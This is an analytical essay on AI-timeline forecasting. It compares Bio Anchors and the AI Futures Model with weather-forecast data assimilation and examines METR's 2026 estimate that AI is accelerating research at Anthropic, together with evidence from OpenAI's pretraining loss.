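Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes 4.3 of the 5 years of error. A wrong growth rate adds the same error every year, so the forecast error grows with the distance to the target. Over twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range, the two rates give dates ten years apart.

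Crox's own figures are further apart, at 2.5-fold a year in the original interactive version of Davidson's model and about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. A millionfold increase takes 15.1 years at the first rate and 5.6 years at the second. Crox also cut the computation needed to automate the whole economy by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a change that Alexander's account leaves out.

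| What Crox changed | Date at which AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Computation needed | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030, the date Alexander quotes. So the growth rates explain only about half of the shift, and the rest comes from a much less certain number.

Nobody can score the forecast dates of 2030 or 2043 yet. Alexander remarks that 2030 fits current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong too. The measurements have shown that the growth rates were wrong, which implies that the date is wrong only if the rest of the model is about right.

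More than one set of parameters can produce the corrected growth rate. To get threefold algorithmic progress out of Davidson's equation, Crox raised the growth of research input to 140% a year and kept the exponent at 1.25, citing Epoch AI research that supports values near it. Keeping the old input growth and raising the exponent to about 6 would have matched the same data. Both versions fit past progress, but their forecasts differ once AI starts doing the research. Doubling the research input makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient in the first version and more than 70 times in the second. An exponent of 6 is hard to believe, but even a modest error in the exponent would matter a lot once AI is doing the research. GraphCast had the same problem when corrections to its starting state and to its parameters fitted past weather about equally well.

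### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

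She then assumed slower progress than this, because researchers could work directly on the efficiency of image recognition but not on that of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, but she said that other people might reasonably adjust in the opposite direction.

The adjustment was not the main problem, because even halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68% a year, far below threefold. With that rate and her other inputs unchanged, a millionfold increase takes 9 years instead of 10.8. Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching a 2012 image model had become easy. Testing a hundred more image models in the same way would have given a more precise estimate of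 progress on that easy task, which was the wrong quantity for the forecast.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness early but mentioned it almost as an aside. The main complaint was that the model restates an assumption that computers will keep getting cheaper. The model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with Cotra's assumed price declines, and 34% with no further declines. Hardware therefore matters over eighty years, but its price turned out not to be the source of the error. Nostalgebraist also wrote that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

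### What regular correction would have changed

Epoch AI did make some corrections. In 2022 it replaced Cotra's projection of available computation with one based on a database of over a hundred real models. It later found that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. By 2024 it had also estimated that algorithms for language models were improving threefold a year, although the data were sparse and it could not separate better algorithms from better training data.

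Suppose a forecaster had assimilated that one estimate. In orders of magnitude, the old rate of 1.3-fold a year is 0.11 and the new rate of threefold is 0.48. If the typical error is 0.15 for the old value and 0.10 for the new one (round numbers chosen for illustration), the Kalman filter gives the new estimate a weight of

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.69

The corrected rate is 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.3-fold. With everything else unchanged, the time for a millionfold increase falls from 10.8 years to 7.4. One observation, available years before anyone could check the final date, removes about two-thirds of the error.

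That only works if the model treats the rate as uncertain. If the old value's typical error is set to zero, the new estimate gets a weight of zero, and no amount of data changes the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Bio Anchors for roughly this in 2022. The model used single fixed values for the halving times of prices and of algorithmic requirements, which he thought made it overconfident. He argued that it should have used ranges that could change over time, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed.

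Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms by 2100, at a thousandfold for the medium anchor. At threefold a year, progress would reach that cap in a little over six years, around 2026. A forecaster who corrected the rate but not the cap would therefore have predicted that algorithmic progress would stop around then.

Cotra (2022) revised her own median forecast to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world, so it wasn't data assimilation, even though it now seems to have moved the date in the right direction.

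Collecting more opinions didn't fix the inputs either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses values from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Their median inputs put transformative AI at around 2090. Most of the difference from Cotra came from slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computation. By the time the comparison appeared, measured prices had shown both price forecasts to be wrong, though Cotra's was closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet and getting about 2030. The same equations gave 2030, 2050 or 2090 depending on whose inputs were used, and measurement can settle such disagreements when they are about growth rates.

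Such corrections have to be repeated, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a bigger share of it. If their growth eventually slows to the same 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute will grow 7.5-fold a year, and a millionfold increase will take 6.9 years. Crox's 2025 correction could go out of date as well, and AI companies' own measurements may change the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress.

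### The number nobody can measure yet

Nobody has built human-level AI, so no benchmark or database records how much computation it needs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that her distribution for this amount covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that her arguments should make anyone much more certain about when human-level AI will arrive.

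Evidence about the requirement arrives slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations, so that each order of magnitude has a 5% chance. When developers reach 10²⁷ without success, three of the 20 orders of magnitude are ruled out and the chance for each of the others rises to 5.9%. The forecaster still has no reason to favor any part of the remaining range. Better estimates of the growth rate still help, because that rate determines how long the search takes. Developers would cross the remaining 17 orders of magnitude in 31 years if computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 17 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

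Crox used Davidson's structure to lower the requirement by drawing more on present-day results. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷, and assumed six orders of magnitude between doing 1% of the tasks and doing all of them. That gives a requirement of 2 × 10³². With a guess of 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, he got 10³⁵, which adds about two and a half years at the faster growth rate. Better surveys of what AI can do in research would improve the estimate of the share of tasks, but they can't yet measure the gap, because no AI system can do all the tasks.

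Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason why the brain's computation should predict what a very different machine would need, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that anyone who claims to predict a novel feature of the far future has to overcome heavy scepticism, and that even a great futurist gets only a few narrow things right. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, reasoning that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

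Alexander replies that as of early 2026 no such break had occurred and that effective compute remained a workable measure of progress. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date, although the fast progress came from existing methods. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 a real change, but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

That may understate their importance. Cotra's model had no separate term for the reinforcement learning and extra computation behind their gains. A forecaster could record the gain as a jump in algorithmic efficiency, and the model would fit the data again. But the fitted rate would include a one-off improvement, and extrapolating that rate would assume that another such improvement arrives on schedule.

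## Measurements from inside AI companies in late 2026

The Bio Anchors forecast went wrong mainly on how fast algorithms would improve. Outsiders have to infer that rate from published models, but AI companies can measure it. In November and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI opened some of their internal records. A few measurements from records like these might improve forecasts more than many extra benchmark scores.

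### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Most of METR's team settled on a factor of two, but METR wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

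From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them scores for models it had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

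The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

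The scores of unreleased models are evidence against the view that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the growth rate never changed. One could argue for that view from released models alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models don't fit it. They do fit a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. Even with the extra points, the size of the lasting change in growth rate is uncertain.

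### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

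The public evidence on AI's contribution is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji votes to estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was poor evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

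A twelvefold gain for researchers can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra explains that if training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. In the check on Bio Anchors, effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year from computation and threefold from algorithms. At those rates, algorithmic progress would have to run 3.2 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra's own estimate for algorithmic progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speedup.

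She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because the easiest improvements are made first. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. A speed-up of 2.5 times needs 6.3 times the labour under the square-root rule (an exponent of 0.5), 3.7 times if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3.

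Growth in computing power for experiments may also have sped up. METR ruled out training computation as the cause, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Using exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research computing, he estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. If both inputs double, progress doubles and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, but some of that labour comes from hiring rather than AI.

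This dispute is partly about words, since one could credit AI with the extra chips if AI was the reason for buying them. But it also affects forecasts, because if the speed-up needed more chips, further speed-ups will need even more, and the supply of chips limits those speed-ups.

Tom Davidson, whose model added the feedback from AI to AI research, assumes the opposite. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he takes the twofold speed-up as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, because, he says, only the growth of labour had accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about research computing, that evidence is weaker. Davidson also argues, against sceptics of AI's role, that if AI added little labour, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens a different link in the same feedback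 loop.

### A later start on reasoning training

The blogger Nostalgebraist proposed a cause that has little to do with AI doing research, in a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. Splitting the ECI by company shows that the trend break of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, is mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models have no such break in 2024 but have one in late 2025, which is also roughly a doubling.

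Each company sped up only once, at a different time. If reasoning training had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the best models would now be improving at four times the original rate, which they are not. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speedup couldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than at OpenAI.

This account fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be in the record. It also fits METR's view that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why progress at Anthropic was still fast a year later, which is the part METR attributes to AI. The scores for each company are also sparse and noisy.

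If the acceleration was a one-off gain from reasoning training, progress should continue at a faster but steady pace. If AI assistance caused it, the pace should tend to keep rising as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. OpenAI is a useful test because it has already had its gain from reasoning training. A second lasting acceleration in its ECI scores would be hard to reconcile with Nostalgebraist's explanation.

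### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

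Cotra and Denain date the change of slope to February 2026. The earlier fall of 0.022 a year means that the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year, compared with 17% a year at the later rate of 0.156. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that the speed-up is about sevenfold in Cotra and Denain's main fit and between fourfold and tenfold in others.

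Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as training grows. A simple version is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the effective compute used in pretraining, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor g every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall therefore gets smaller over time. A scaling law with steady growth predicts a gradual slowdown, and OpenAI's loss did the reverse.

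For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of g has to rise at least sevenfold, so g has to grow to at least its seventh power, whatever the values of A and α.

| Yearly growth in pretraining effective compute before 2026 | Growth needed for loss to fall seven times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 10.5-fold |
| 2-fold | 128-fold |
| 10.7-fold | 16 million-fold |

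The last row uses the industry-wide rate from the check on Bio Anchors, which implies that OpenAI's effective compute grew an implausible 16 million-fold in a year. If the scaling law held at all, OpenAI's pretraining must have been growing very slowly before 2026, so the acceleration could be a return to the normal rate.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's null hypothesis is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then used computing power that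 it previously could not exploit, though gw does not claim that this is definitely true.

Loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year since late 2022. A forecaster who attributes the faster fall since February to a backlog that will run out might expect a further fall of about 0.1 over the next two years. One who extends the trend since February expects a fall of 0.31.

Anthropic's loss gives some support to the backlog explanation. After Kaplan published it on 4 December, METR wrote that it also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable.

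A change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could explain some of the flat stretch, unless OpenAI corrected for it. If the new method splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That plot would help show how much of the acceleration came from bigger training runs.

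### What loss misses

Kaplan's main objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised models' ECI scores but hardly changed their loss. He also argues that a limit based on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. These two points are about regulation, but they also matter to forecasters, because a measure becomes a worse guide to progress when companies have a reason to manipulate it.

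The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss changed slope but three METR researchers reported no matching trend break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, according to Techkoll's summary of their 5 December research note. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures only next-token prediction, while benchmark scores depend on both abilities.

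Suppose a model's score is the sum of the two abilities. In the first period, token prediction adds 2 points a year and working through problems adds 12. In the second, they add 10 and 4. The score rises by 14 points a year in both periods, but someone who measures only token prediction would see progress become five times faster.

METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the explanation is right, a structural model of AI progress needs at least two state variables instead of the single ability score used now. Forecasters could then estimate both by combining loss and benchmark results, as weather centres combine readings from instruments that measure different properties of the air.

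### Test tasks and real work

OpenAI and Google have also published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with estimates based on benchmarks. He converted the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 into a task time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

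Much of this gap comes from comparing the best model from any company with OpenAI's and Google's own models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from one index to another, and it falls in a range where METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable. Weather centres had trouble with this kind of converted data when they turned satellite radiation measurements into temperature profiles before assimilating them.

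A ratio of 33 is still very large, but an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real work. Some internal tasks may be impossible for reasons that have nothing to do with length, such as missing information or an idea that was never going to work. Naam discusses this objection. Its possible size follows from METR's success curve, with the exponent of 0.86 implied by the original results:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Factor by which the 80% task time horizon shrinks |
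|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 19% | 33 |
| 20% or more | No task is short enough |

If 19% of internal tasks were impossible, that alone would account for the gap between OpenAI's internal figure and the matched benchmark figure, while the 50% task time horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.7. The 80% figure can therefore depend heavily on which tasks a company counts, though this doesn't show that 19% is the right number.

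However, a fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain a growing gap. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Kwa and colleagues had found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy test tasks, so the slower rise would reflect a real difference between tests and work. But four months is a short record, and the mix of work OpenAI's staff hand to AI may have changed in that time.

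The underlying problem is the observation operator, the rule that links a state to an instrument's reading. Test scores and records of internal work measure a model's ability differently, so each needs its own rule. Forecasters who treat a benchmark time as the length of real task that AI can complete assume that the same rule applies to both.

If time horizons on benchmarks were always 33 times those in real work, the correction would be simple. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, each milestone would come about 22 months later in real work than on benchmarks. The growth rate in real work matters more to the forecast. Going from OpenAI's 12 minutes to month-long tasks of 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, which is three and a half years at 131 days per doubling and seven years at half that speed. A few more years of internal figures, measured the same way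 each time, would help to settle which rate is right, but more scores on the existing benchmarks would not.

### Measuring where the forecast is most uncertain

Weather services sometimes take extra measurements where they should most improve the forecast, for example by dropping instruments from aircraft flown into hurricanes. The poor European forecast of February 2014 shows why location matters, since about half of its error came from a part of the tropical Pacific with few wind measurements.

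AI forecasts gain most from better measurements of the growth rate and its causes. Suppose a forecaster knows the current level of an index to within 2 points and its yearly growth to within 7, and that these errors are independent. Two years ahead, the variance of the forecast is 2² + (2 × 7)² = 200, a typical error of 14.1 points. Knowing today's level perfectly would only reduce the typical error to 14.0. A second, independent measurement of the growth rate, also accurate to within 7 points, would reduce it to 10.1.

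Internal records can correct inputs to a structural model that no benchmark measures, such as training computation. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of its training computation had typically been too high. If the models are as capable as their scores suggest but used less computation than estimated, better algorithms must have contributed more to their capability.

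Forecasters received METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, whereas a weather centre receives the readings themselves. Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that this information could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that finding.

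METR based its estimate partly on the AECI, so a forecaster who assimilates both the AECI's 1.9 and METR's "about twice" counts some of the same evidence twice. This leads to overconfidence, as it did with the thermometers that shared a fault. The redactions also prevent outsiders from calculating how much new information METR's estimate adds, which makes it hard to decide how much weight to give it.

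A company can also describe the same internal evidence differently in public and in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

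Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures to publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give several outside organisations ongoing access to its data. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety.

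METR's assessment is still only one data point. A lasting acceleration and a one-off catch-up can look the same over one year, so forecasters will need the same internal measurements again in 2027 to tell them apart.

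## The AI Futures Model and its correction in November 2026

Five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used the estimate to correct its simulation of AI progress, the AI Futures Model. The group had released the model in December 2025 and had already revised it twice. It is a structural model like Bio Anchors, but the group keeps comparing it with new results, which probably makes it the closest thing in AI forecasting to a weather centre's cycle of forecast and correction.

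### How the model works

The model simulates a leading AI company. Its inputs are the company's training computation, its computing power for experiments and its human research staff. All three have grown quickly, and the model allows their growth to slow as chips, money and skilled people run short. In outline, it computes

research effort = experiments run × value gained per experiment

In the model, the number of experiments depends on coding labour and computing power. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, but each further gain takes more effort because ideas become harder to find.

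Effective compute determines how capable the company's AI is. More capable AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, which increases research effort and makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's 2023 model had a similar loop. The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately because faster coding helps less and less once the company runs short of computing power for experiments, while better taste gets more out of the same experiments.

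The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. The first is an automated coder. A company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher. A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The third is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

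Bio Anchors estimated the computation needed for such AI from the brain, while the AI Futures Model originally estimated it from METR's results. The model started from a guess at how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete, extended METR's trend to that length, and calculated how much effective compute the company would have when the trend reached it.

### Parameters that rest on judgement

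The authors acknowledge that only some of the parameter values have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They had to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median researcher does.

One guess concerns the shape of METR's trend. The authors expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, so they think the task time horizon should at some point rise to infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

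4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months

and the task time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it is today. If AI can now do 2.4-hour tasks and an automated coder needs to do year-long ones (2,000 hours), the wait is 26 months. With a constant doubling time it would be 39 months.

This assumption also makes the forecast less sensitive to measurements. If the true starting value were a tenth of 2.4 hours, the wait would grow by four months on the accelerating curve and by 13 months on the constant one. Very different data could therefore give nearly the same date, as long as the 10% stayed fixed.

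In 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long critique of the model behind the original *AI 2027* scenario. It said that Lifland's update of the model that June had made progress on some of the objections but that most still stood. The main objection, quoted in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, was that a model needs a strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. Arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only make people more overconfident, titotal declined to offer a rival model and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

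The authors replied, correctly, that they had never told anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. The model's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Their reply addresses the charge of overconfidence better than the charge that nobody had validated the model.

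The December 2025 rebuild of the model gives titotal some support. It moved the date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because of a change in how the model represents the automation of research, and less because of new data. If a change of equations can move a date that far, the earlier equations can't have been well established.

### The updates of April and August

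During 2026 the forecast dates moved back towards the present. The table gives the authors' median forecasts for an automated coder, after they adjusted the model's results for factors it leaves out.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for three new models. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of the task time horizon, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Finally, Kokotajlo had required an automated coder to complete three-year tasks with 80% success, and he reduced this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed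 him.

A plain exponential extrapolation from 2.4 hours, a fifth of METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, shows roughly how much each change matters. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings three-year tasks forward by 17 months, and the lower requirement brings them forward by another six. So most of the change came from measurements, and a smaller but noticeable part came from an impression of one model. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader inferred that the forecasts are fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seem, and was told this was basically correct.

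In August the authors made METR's trend only one of three ways to estimate when coding will be automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend should curve upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions. One of the new methods extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, the authors' favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

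They assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If programmers now work u times as fast with AI, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives May 2028. But estimates of the present speed-up varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey had found 4.

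| Speed-up in August 2026 | Automated coder, with a five-month doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

The growth rate is no easier to measure. The AI Futures Project notes that the figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The project allowed for the later model being unusually strong for its date, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

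The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same person guessed the parameters for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the output of the simple speed-up formula before setting his parameters for it.

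The ranges remained wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The group also compares the pace of events with *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%, with AI's contribution to research far behind the other measures. METR's report later changed that measure the most.

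### The November correction

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old pace, close to their figure.

This is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Under Cotra's square-root rule and the growth rates measured since Bio Anchors, achieving it takes 6.3 times as much research labour.

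In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that when the group reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, the scenario reached 1.7 in about April 2027. If METR was right, AI's contribution to research had gone from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

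The correction left the model's equations and parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

They also tried adding a second observation, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the predicted dates later. Simulations that reached 1.7 in November had typically risen faster than the two observations imply, so matching both left the slower ones. As a toy calculation, suppose the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If the speed-up was 1.1 in May, it reaches 5 a little over five months after November. If it was 1.2 in May, it takes more than eight months. A second measurement from half a year earlier is valuable because it helps estimate the growth rate, which can't be done from a single reading.

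METR's report was the biggest single reason the authors changed their own forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, every author expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

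The evidence for 1.7 is weaker than the evidence for 1.9. 凤凰网 points out that a public graph supports the 1.9, while the 80% share depends on METR's reading of internal material. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of what staff told METR describes the loop in the model. According to 凤凰网, one researcher used to need a day or two to code an idea and get the experiment running, and now tries more ideas because AI does that work. Others give AI agents ten ideas at once.

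### Was the starting state wrong, or the model?

Lifland and colleagues considered whether different parameters or changes to the model could explain why its forecast had been so far off, but reached no strong conclusion. A rough calculation suggests an inaccurate starting state could account for much of the error.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast. If the speed-up minus 1 then grew with his five-month doubling time, programmers would be 2.5 times as fast by November. If all research labour sped up as much as programming, which is a generous assumption, the square-root rule and the measured growth rates would make overall progress 1.3 times as fast. Starting from the survey's figure of 4 instead gives 1.6, close to METR's estimate.

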